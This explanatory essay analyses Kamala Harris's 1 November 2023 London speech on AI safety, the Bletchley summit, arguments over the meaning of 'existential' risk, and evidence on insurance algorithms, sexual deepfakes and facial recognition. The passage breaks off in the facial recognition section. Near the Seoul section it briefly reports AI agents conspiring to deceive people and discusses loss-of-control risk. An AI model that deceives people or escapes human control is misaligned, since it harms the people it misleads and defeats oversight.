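# Kamala Harris's London Speech on the Future of AI, 1 November 2023

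## What Harris said in London and why she was there

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, gave a 16-minute speech on artificial intelligence at the US Embassy in London. She argued that "AI safety" should cover the harm AI already does to people as well as threats to humanity as a whole, and she announced several US measures, including a new institute for testing AI models. She had come to Britain for the AI Safety Summit, a two-day international conference that the British government held at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles from London.

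Harris spoke in London on 1 November, the day the summit opened, while delegates were already meeting at Bletchley. The countries present agreed the summit's main statement, the Bletchley Declaration, that same day, as the UK government (2023) announced. Harris joined the summit on its second day.

### The Vice President and the AI companies

Harris never held a formal title in AI policy, but Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argued in Digital Planet's *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI* (2024) that she was the senior official behind much of it. On 4 May 2023 she and other officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. She told them that companies have "an ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, according to TheGrio's *Vice President Harris meets with CEOs about risks of artificial intelligence*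 (2023).

The White House traces the voluntary commitments to that meeting. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made these safety promises, which have no legal force, on 21 July, and 15 companies had made them by November. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists eight promises, including testing systems for security flaws before release. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) records that they also included sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity. In July Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* shows that she rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protection, a phrase she used again in London.

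On 30 October, two days before the speech, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI (President Trump revoked it in January 2025). An executive order directs federal agencies to use powers they already have and cannot make new law. Biden took this route because Congress had sent him no AI bill, as NY1's *VP Harris delivers remarks on AI in the U.K* (2023) explained. The strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require companies working on advanced models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Many of them had already promised to do so. Much of the rest, according to GZERO Media (2023), requested studies, reports and recommendations. The order assigned six departments work on matters such as civil rights and critical infrastructure, and called for standards from the National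 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on watermarking AI-generated content. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told GZERO that the order stopped short of banning harmful uses in federal law enforcement. Brent Skorup of the libertarian Mercatus Center worried that it would subject modest-sized firms to government scrutiny they had never expected.

### What Sunak wanted

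In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), had said he would push for the first international statement on the risks of AI and propose an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the science. He also announced what he called the world's first AI Safety Institute. He warned that AI might make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this yet, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

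Sunak's officials narrowed the agenda further. The summit concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), singled out two kinds of risk. One was misuse, for example by someone who gets AI's help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The officials left misinformation, bias and discrimination to other international forums and to each country's domestic policy, though they said they did not mean to play these down. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy in the United States, likewise said that Sunak did not want to duplicate the G7's work, according to a Washington Post report carried by ITPro Today as *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

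The same British paper, however, described AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether to individuals, groups, nations or the world. The British government's definition was therefore already close to the view Harris came to argue for. The two governments differed over what a two-day summit of leaders should focus on and how soon to write rules.

### The speech in order

Around 250 guests attended, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023). Harris began by saying that leaders have a duty to protect the public from AI's harms and to ensure that everyone can enjoy its benefits. She listed new medicines, better harvests and help against climate change as benefits, then warned of cyberattacks on a new scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions". People call these existential threats, she said,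 because they could endanger humanity's existence. (In the technical sense, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.) She called such threats profound "without question" and said they demand global action. Both of her examples involve misuse, and she did not mention loss of control, the other half of Sunak's agenda, in the speech.

Then she turned to present harms, the damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people or institutions. These too, she said, "feel existential" to many people. She gave four examples, each as a question:

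- A senior loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, images that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing what she did not do.
- A young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition.
- People around the world can no longer tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-enabled disinformation.

Harris asked whether AI's present harms were not also existential for the people affected, for their families and for democracy. Before the speech, a White House official told reporters that Harris often asks "existential to whom?" and that present harms can feel as serious to individuals as catastrophic risks would be to humanity.

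After these examples, Harris said that to define AI safety, governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable populations. The excerpts her office released in advance had "we must consider", but in the speech she used the slightly softer "I offer that we must consider".

Harris then spoke briefly about her mother, a scientist at a publicly funded research university whose two goals in life were to raise her two daughters and to end breast cancer. Harris said she learned early from her mother about the power of innovation to save lives. She told this story straight after the list of harms, presenting herself as a supporter of science before she asked for limits on what companies do with it.

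The announcements took up most of the second half of the speech. Harris first went over earlier work, including the AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for the design and use of AI, and three measures from the new executive order: a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals, tools to help consumers recognise AI-generated content, and a requirement that developers submit safety test results. She then turned to the new items, but gave much less information about them than the White House fact sheet issued with the speech.

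| Measure | What Harris said aloud | What the fact sheet added |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | It will create "rigorous standards" for testing AI models | Its place inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department; guidance on watermarking and algorithmic discrimination |
| Federal use of AI | The government is taking steps towards requirements that its own AI serve the public interest | Draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), open for public comment |
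| Military AI | 30 countries have joined a US commitment to responsible use | 31 countries, with their names |
| Philanthropy | Ten foundations have made an initial commitment of $200 million | The foundations' names and a total of "more than $200 million" |
| Other steps | Nothing | A hackathon against AI-voiced robocalls; a call for international standards on authenticating content; a planned pledge on government AI with a coalition of 38 countries |

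The second row matters most for what came later. OMB is the White House office whose instructions bind federal agencies. Harris did not mention it or say that the requirements were only a draft. Under that draft, agencies would have to assess the impact of AI that affects people's rights or safety, train its operators, consult the public and offer a way to appeal against harm. It covered health, policing, immigration and federal benefits, among other fields. In these fields, algorithmic discrimination, the unjustified worse treatment of a group by an automated system, can deprive someone of a benefit or a job. Harris said she intended such domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy".

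Near the end of the speech, Harris said that commercial interests now decide how companies build, train, test and secure large language models, and that these decisions can affect all of society. She therefore described the companies' voluntary commitments as a "minimum — minimum — baseline" and only a first step. She argued from history that without regulation and strong government oversight, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over customers, communities and democracy. She named no company and gave no example, though she had dealt with such cases as attorney general of California. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023), she said she had worked there to protect older people from online scammers. Voluntary commitments also have a practical weakness, because without legal force they give the government nothing to enforce if a company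 drops them.

Harris called for legislation that "strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation" and urged Congress to act swiftly. She pointed out that existing laws on privacy, transparency and consumer protection already apply to AI companies. She then rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, saying "We can and we must do both," and closed by returning to AI's benefits.

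Chan and Lawless (2023), in *UK summit tackles the risks from cutting-edge AI*, an Associated Press report, quoted Harris on "societal harms that are already happening". The phrase is not in the transcript and comes from the official's background briefing.

### Did she upstage the host?

Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt of Politico called the speech "a raw show of U.S. power" and its passage on present harms "a gentle rebuke" to Sunak's summit. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that supported Harris, reprinted their article in *FLASHBACK* (2024). Her aides told the reporters that one aim was to present the American approach as a blueprint for every country, including Britain. Officials said she had also pressed colleagues since June for a timetable for the executive order so that she would not arrive empty-handed.

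In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive". Bloomberg also reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) reported that she had invited research groups to a closed event at the embassy that same Wednesday, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. A source in Britain's technology department said the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, but that the department would prefer guests to stay.

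In public, British ministers showed no annoyance. When Bloomberg asked whether Washington was stealing Britain's thunder, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said the two countries were working "hand in glove" (*Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech*, 2023). The White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023) records Sunak telling Harris at Downing Street that her speech was "incredibly significant". Such courtesies between allies prove little. A British official was more specific, telling Bloomberg that the Americans had disclosed their plan for an institute months before and that both sides had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. That account makes it unlikely that the institute took Britain by surprise, but it does not explain the rival event at the embassy.

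At Bletchley on 2 November, Harris was warmer towards her host, Sunak, but held to the same argument. She attended two sessions, the first with other leaders and the second with leaders, company executives and civil society (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*). Afterwards, according to the White House transcript of her remarks to reporters, she praised Sunak's "great leadership". She said that part of the American role had been to require some appreciation of "the full spectrum of risks", and that existential threats should be defined partly by "who they may harm". She also described the new institute as part of the executive order, although the fact sheet had presented it as a separate initiative that built on the order. When a reporter asked whether the other leaders were now leaning towards her view, she talked mainly about civil society, for which she claimed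 "a great impact". That claim has some support, since the Washington Post had reported, citing one unnamed person, that her office helped to get civil society leaders invited.

It is more doubtful that she changed the summit's agenda. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union call fairness, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important" before discussing frontier AI and its potential for "catastrophic" harm. The speech cannot have produced that wording, because Britain's technology secretary announced the signing as the meeting began, though American negotiators may have influenced it earlier. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants on both days wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency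 as frontier risks, and that views differed on which should have priority. Matt Clifford, who led Sunak's preparations for the summit, told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown".

The summit's results stayed close to Sunak's plan. In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) listed four results: the declaration, a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an agreement between governments and companies to test new models before release, and further summits in South Korea and France. He credited the testing agreement partly to Harris, since it depended on both Britain and the United States having a safety institute.

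## Can a harm to one person be existential?

Harris's argument for a wide definition of AI safety has two premises and a conclusion. In the White House transcript it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI threats, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, could endanger humanity's existence, and they demand global action.
2. Other AI harms are already happening. They "also feel existential" to many people, and they too demand action.
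3. Therefore governments, in defining AI safety, must address the full spectrum of AI risk.

Harris called present harms "additional" threats and did not rank them above or below the catastrophic ones. "We must manage all these dangers," she said.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises, because a threat can require government action without being a matter of AI safety. If companies use AI to fix prices, for example, they harm the public, but officials would normally treat that as a competition case. Harris therefore also needs the premise that every serious harm from AI is a safety issue. She did not argue for it, and someone defending a narrower definition of AI safety would reject it.

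### Two senses of "existential"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its technical meaning in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, applying it to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defined it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He included extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia such as worldwide totalitarian rule. Under both definitions the harm must be permanent as well as vast, so a war that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

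Three of Harris's four cases concern one person or one family, so they are far from existential in this sense, but Bostrom's paper does cover such risks. It sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by severity (endurable or terminal). His example of an endurable personal risk was a stolen car, and his example of a terminal one was death. An existential risk is both global and terminal. When Harris asked whether losing a healthcare plan was "not existential for him", she was judging the harm by its severity alone.

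Even then, the personal cases are only sometimes terminal. A senior who loses his health insurance in the middle of cancer treatment may die as a result, or he may find a new plan within a month. Explicit deepfakes can wreck a woman's work and relationships, and a partner who threatens her with them may also be violent, but the images themselves do not kill her. A wrongly imprisoned man can be released, though he cannot get back the lost years, and Harris asked whether his imprisonment was existential "for his family", not for him. In such cases, "existential" means something like "life as they knew it is over". People do use the word that way, but it is a different claim from the one about humanity.

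Harris also applied the word "existential" loosely to catastrophic threats. She spoke of bioweapons that "could endanger the lives of millions", which is a small fraction of the world's roughly 8 billion people. To be existential in Ord's sense, a bioweapon would have to kill nearly everyone or leave the survivors unable to recover. The same goes for a cyberattack, however large.

Democracy is a different case because an institution can cease to exist. If disinformation could destroy a democracy, it is an existential threat to that democracy, and Harris was using the word literally. Whether it is also an existential risk for humanity depends on how far the damage spreads and whether people can undo it. A permanent, worldwide loss of self-government might qualify, as one of Ord's dystopias, but one country's slide into autocracy would not, since countries have recovered from that before.

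In her 2025 paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described another way such damage could become existential. She distinguished decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, typically one in which a superintelligent system takes over or destroys humanity. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, surveillance, loss of trust and economic instability. These weaken a society's institutions until a further shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

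Kasirzadeh's account helps Harris somewhat, mostly with the fourth case. Disinformation could plausibly contribute to such a process, but one wrongful arrest adds very little to it. Kasirzadeh built a scenario without estimating its probability, so she showed only that the path is conceivable. Defending Harris this way is also odd, because the young father's imprisonment would then matter because it helps to weaken society, when Harris's point was surely that it matters to him and his family.

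### Does the argument depend on the word?

A critic can charge Harris with equivocation, the fallacy of using one word in two senses while reasoning as if it had only one. In her first premise, an existential threat is something that could end humanity, but in her second it is something that could ruin a life. Her phrasing leaves her open to this charge, because she first said that present harms "feel" existential and then asked four times whether they *are*. A listener who answers yes each time may conclude that a faulty insurance algorithm and an engineered plague are threats of the same kind.

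The best reply is that Harris does not need the word "existential". Without it, the second premise is still that AI is doing grave harm to people now and that governments should act. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a harm that has already happened, and few would deny that wrongful imprisonment is grave. Her conclusion follows if we add the premise that serious harms from AI are matters of safety.

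That reply would not be enough to defend the stronger conclusion that present harms deserve the same priority as a threat to everyone. Harris never drew that conclusion, but her audience had reason to infer it, since her practical dispute with Sunak was over what leaders should address first. Her argument does not settle that question.

Angus Colwell, in *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* for the conservative British magazine The Spectator, called the speech "impressively rubbish" and "14 minutes of waffle". He considered AI the most important issue facing humanity and wondered whether President Biden had handed it to Harris because Biden thought it "a bit airy". The criticism is unfair to the second half of the speech, which contained several concrete announcements, but fairer to her reasoning about risk, where she offered four rhetorical questions and no figures or named victims.

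### Comparing a certain harm with an unlikely catastrophe

Anyone setting priorities needs to know how likely each harm is and how many people it would affect. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of people affected. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works.

A government can pay for one of two programmes. One is an audit of a healthcare algorithm that wrongly cuts off 20,000 people a year, 100 of whom die as a result. The audit would prevent all of this. The other is a programme of tests on advanced AI models, which would slightly lower the chance that AI kills everyone that year. The audit saves 100 lives for certain. What the tests are worth depends on the assumptions:

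| Reduction in the chance of extinction | People counted | Expected lives saved by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8 billion alive today | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 billion alive today | 8 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 billion alive today and 800 billion who might live later | 808 |

The tests do much better than the other programme on the first line but worse on the second. Counting only people alive today, the two programmes do equally well if the tests reduce the risk by 1 in 80 million. No one can measure a probability that small, so the answer depends on a guess. It also depends on a moral judgement about future people, to whom Bostrom and Ord give great weight. Counting future people reverses the result on the second line, even though the facts about AI stay the same.

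The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out the 19,900 people who lost their cover and survived. An analyst could add them, but would first have to decide how many such losses equal one death. The calculation also leaves out rights. An innocent man in prison has a claim to be released, and that claim is no weaker because the money would save more lives elsewhere. A state that imprisoned him has a responsibility for his case that it does not have for every possible disaster.

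Other considerations favour the tests. Officials who discover a faulty algorithm can repair it later and compensate some of the victims, but no one could learn from an extinction. But governments can usually pay for both the audit and the tests, which is more or less what Harris was asking for.

### Broad and narrow meanings of AI safety

*What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation* read the speech much more favourably than The Spectator did. Transformer, which covers AI policy, published it when Harris looked likely to become the Democratic presidential nominee in 2024. It credited her with taking existential risk seriously and, "along with" that, with an interest in broadening AI safety to cover present harms, without treating the two as conflicting. It also listed her ties to the technology industry, including a brother-in-law who was Uber's chief legal officer, but said they did not seem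 to have affected her approach to regulation.

Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have since argued for the premise that Harris left out. Their 2025 paper, *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, defended what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They acknowledged that many people in the field talk differently, either defining its goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems or treating it as a branch of safety engineering. But they were asking which concept it would be best to have, and they chose the broad one because it shows what work on bias, misinformation and privacy has in common with work on catastrophic risk, and because it leads people to judge each project on its merits.

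This definition would cover all four of Harris's cases, though not all of them fit easily. An abusive man who threatens a woman with a deepfake causes the harm himself, using AI as a tool. A strict reading of "caused by AI systems" might therefore exclude her case, but it would also exclude a terrorist's use of AI to design a pathogen, which almost everyone counts as a safety problem.

Balint Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reached a similar view from the research literature. Their review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, also published in 2025, covered several hundred papers and found much work on concrete problems in existing systems, such as making models robust against hostile inputs and working out how they reach their outputs. They warned that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt that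 risk against safety measures in general. The review shows that the narrow definition does not describe the field accurately, but it gives less support to Harris's full list, because making a model robust is a different problem from deciding when the police may rely on a facial recognition match.

There is still a good case for a narrow definition of "AI safety". Courts, regulators and civil rights laws already deal with discrimination, fraud and wrongful arrest, however imperfectly, but few institutions existed in 2023 to stop an AI system that its developers could not control. The expertise also differs, since a specialist in testing models for dangerous abilities may know nothing about health insurance. An institute responsible for every harm could spend its budget on the familiar ones and still report that it was working on AI safety. On this view, the term is useful because it names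 a neglected problem, and widening it leaves that problem without a name.

These are good reasons for giving some teams a narrow job, but weaker reasons for a narrow definition, since one can define a field broadly and still divide up the work. The British government did this at Bletchley, using a broad definition and a narrow agenda. A broad definition cannot set priorities, so anyone who adopts Harris's has to set them separately.

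### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics go further than Harris and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI is hurting now. She did not make that claim in London, although her habit of asking "existential to whom?" hints at it.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the idea in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, published in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination or misinformation, or about its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

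Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Among the public, at least, worrying more about one danger does not seem to mean worrying less about another.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said after reading a few headlines. Legislators have limited time and ministries have limited budgets, so attention could still be scarce among policymakers. One politician's platform at least shows that the two concerns can go together. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan in 2026, called AI an existential risk and wanted to halt frontier research. He also wanted to ban the use of AI to deny medical care or to make hiring and firing decisions, according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond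 to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026). The ban on using AI to deny care would cover the senior in Harris's speech.

The complaint about distraction has persisted, however. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in an article for the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect mockingly titled *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, favoured using existing laws and suggested that AI companies might want a slowdown for financial reasons, not for safety. Harris had made part of this case in London when she pointed to the laws that already bind AI companies.

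### From London to Seoul

At a conference in October 2025, Harris was still speaking of the "risks and harms" of unchecked AI (Fortune, *Kamala Harris voices concern over "risks and harms" of unchecked AI*, 2025). By the following autumn, her emphasis had shifted towards catastrophe, as had the rest of American politics. Colvin reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all called for more government oversight after a series of hacks revealed AI agents conspiring to deceive people. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX".

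In mid-September 2026 Harris posted a statement on X backing a responsible slowdown in AI development. According to the Turkish news report *Kamala Harris, Yapay Zeka Gelişimini Yavaşlatma Çağrısı Yaptı* (Kalaycı, 2026), she praised AI's progress in medicine but warned that without sensible safeguards AI could escape human control altogether. She asked Congress to create a federal oversight agency and Trump to seek an international treaty.

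She went into more detail on 14 October, at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul. The fullest record is her own text, *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances* (Harris, 2026). She said the world had not faced an existential risk on the scale of those from AI since the arrival of nuclear weapons. "By the industry's own admission", these included bioweapons that could kill millions, cyberattacks that could paralyse financial, energy and health systems, and loss of control, in which AI agents "go rogue". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), listed her three existential dangers as cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons and systems escaping human control. "AI-enabled weapons" is broader than the bioweapons in her text.

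Two of these dangers were in the London speech. The third, loss of control, was not, and it fits Bostrom's and Ord's definitions best because the loss could be permanent and affect everyone. Harris no longer listed harms to a patient, a family or a democracy as existential dangers. She still wanted guardrails under which "privacy is paramount" and everyone has equal access to opportunity. But she now put "safety and security" first and named privacy and equal access separately, whereas in London she had wanted "safety" to cover threats to individuals and communities too. The change may partly reflect the occasion, since a speech on foreign policy naturally focuses on dangers that cross borders.

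Her account of the London trip had also changed. In Seoul she described it as a call for international safety standards, then mentioned the principles on military AI and the voluntary commitments, but not her argument about present harms.

Her demands in Seoul were much firmer than in London in 2023, when she had asked for legislation that would not stifle innovation. She repeated her call to slow frontier development and said Washington must require independent monitoring and testing, as well as an emergency shut-off. She still denied that the United States had to choose between safety and winning the AI race, according to 650 KENI's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026).

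The same outlet, citing The Next Web, reported that she had proposed a federal body to oversee the development and testing of AI, and a treaty with countries including China on dangerous uses and the speed of development. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with Kalaycı's on both proposals. In her Seoul text, Harris said America should "bring China to the table" to help slow development and encourage global standards for testing and transparency. She had not mentioned China in London, although it signed the Bletchley Declaration that day. Politico, in an article reprinted by Tech Oversight (2024), called China's signing a diplomatic coup for Britain.

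## Evidence on the four harms she named

Harris gave no source for her four examples, so nobody outside her office can say which cases she had in mind, if any. But we can still examine whether similar harms were happening by November 2023, how they come about, and what has come to light since.

### Health cover

In March 2023, Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who was in a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. She had to spend her life savings and enrol in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's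 decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

The algorithm, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. It estimates how long a patient will need care by searching the records of about 6 million earlier patients for people with a similar diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. Insurers use it in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that about half of eligible Americans choose over government-run Medicare. The government pays these plans a fixed monthly amount per member, so a shorter stay saves the plan money.

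Payment ends only after someone at the insurer or naviHealth decides that the patient no longer meets Medicare's criteria and sends a notice. The patient then has to leave, or stay at her own expense while she appeals, through as many as five stages. How much the prediction affects patients depends on how closely the people deciding follow it. In Walter's case, a naviHealth medical director cited it two days before the denial. Even an accurate estimate is a bad deadline, because if patients like Walter need 16.6 days on average, many of them need longer.

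KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* described another case from before the speech. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Judith Sullivan, 76, when she could walk only a few feet with help. She stayed another 18 days and received a bill for $10,406.36. She appealed and lost, most recently before an administrative law judge.

Both women remained members of their plans, but the insurer stopped paying for one stay, so Harris's phrase "kicked off" does not describe what happened to them. It better describes people losing cover through automated eligibility systems. In 2024, for example, a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had unlawfully ended people's Medicaid cover after errors in such a system. However, that software applied programmed rules, and few people would call it AI.

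The estates of two patients filed the best-known lawsuit over nH Predict on 14 November 2023, thirteen days after Harris spoke, so it cannot have been her source. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of medical professionals while knowing that it had a 90% error rate.

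Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, traced the 90% figure to the share of appealed denials that were reversed (Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, so the figure doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for all denials, though some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal.

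UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is only a guide to the help a patient may need, that Medicare's criteria and the member's plan determine coverage, and that the suit has no merit. Becker's repeated the statement in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Potter, however, pointed to internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

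*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has the firmest numbers, which come from company data. UnitedHealthcare initially refused 1.4% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. Its refusal rate across all types of care hardly changed. These were refusals to admit patients, not decisions to end a stay early, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. The staff did not determine whether software or human discretion caused the rise.

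No court has ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. On 13 February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let the contract claims proceed, which rest on plan documents saying that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealthcare to hand over documents on the tool's development, projected savings and internal oversight, but not its source code or data. Under the timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides were still arguing over a late defence. The plaintiffs argue partly that members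 overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had paid for (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

Regulators acted faster than the courts. Federal rules announced before the speech and in force since January 2024 require Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a health professional with relevant expertise review any denial on medical grounds. UnitedHealthcare told KFF Health News that its practices were already consistent with the rules. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy worried about enforcement, because the rules mention no specific penalties.

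### Sexual deepfakes

A man who wants to threaten a woman with a sexual deepfake needs only an ordinary photograph of her. "Nudification" apps use an image model to replace her clothes with an invented naked body, while other tools put her face into a pornographic video. A partner or former partner usually has plenty of photographs and knows her family, friends and employer. The threat can work even though the image is false, because she can't be sure that everyone who sees it will believe it is fake.

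Explicit deepfakes were common well before Harris spoke. In its report *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. But many of these showed actresses and musicians, and a count of public videos doesn't include pictures made to threaten one person.

Surveys measure something closer to the harm in her example. Umbach and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims. Flynn and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, found a rate of about 14% in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, but asked about all digitally altered sexual images, including those made with ordinary editing software. Both figures exclude people who never learned that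 such an image of them existed.

There is no good estimate of how often partners do this with deepfakes. The nearest figures concern threats to share intimate images in general. *The Naked Threat* (2020), a survey-based report by the British domestic abuse charity Refuge, found that one in 14 adults in England and Wales had received such a threat. Of the women who had, 72% said it came from a current or former partner. Harris's example fits this well-documented pattern of abuse, but with AI the abuser no longer needs a real intimate picture.

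AI has also made production much faster. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in *Grok Floods X with Sexualized Images of Women and Children* (2026) that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. The group extrapolated from a sample and did not establish how many showed real people without their consent.

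Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law six days before Harris's speech, made it a crime in England and Wales to share intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent or to threaten to do so. The United States had state laws but no federal crime of this kind until President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Under that act, publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent can bring up to two years in prison, and threatening to publish one can bring up to 18 months. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

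If the abuser threatens to publish the pictures, the provision on threats covers Harris's case almost exactly. But the act does not punish someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it to himself, and the removal deadline helps only after publication. Civil liberties groups object that people could use removal requests to take down lawful material, since platforms have little time to check each request.

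The European Union has gone further and banned nudification apps. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission (2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), EU legislators added the ban to the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, through an amendment in force since July. The ban is too recent to have a measurable effect, and regulators will find it hard to reach people who run image models on their own computers.

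### Facial recognition

By November 2023, several men in the United States had been through much of what Harris described in her third example. The best known was Robert Williams, a father of two young daughters. Detroit police arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Their evidence was a false facial recognition match and a witness who had picked him from a photo lineup. They held him for about 30 hours.

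A search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, often a blurred frame from a security camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with those for each photograph in a database, and returns the most similar people as possible matches. The culprit may not be in the database. If the software compares one face with 10 million photographs and flags one innocent person in a million, police get ten innocent people who each resemble the suspect.

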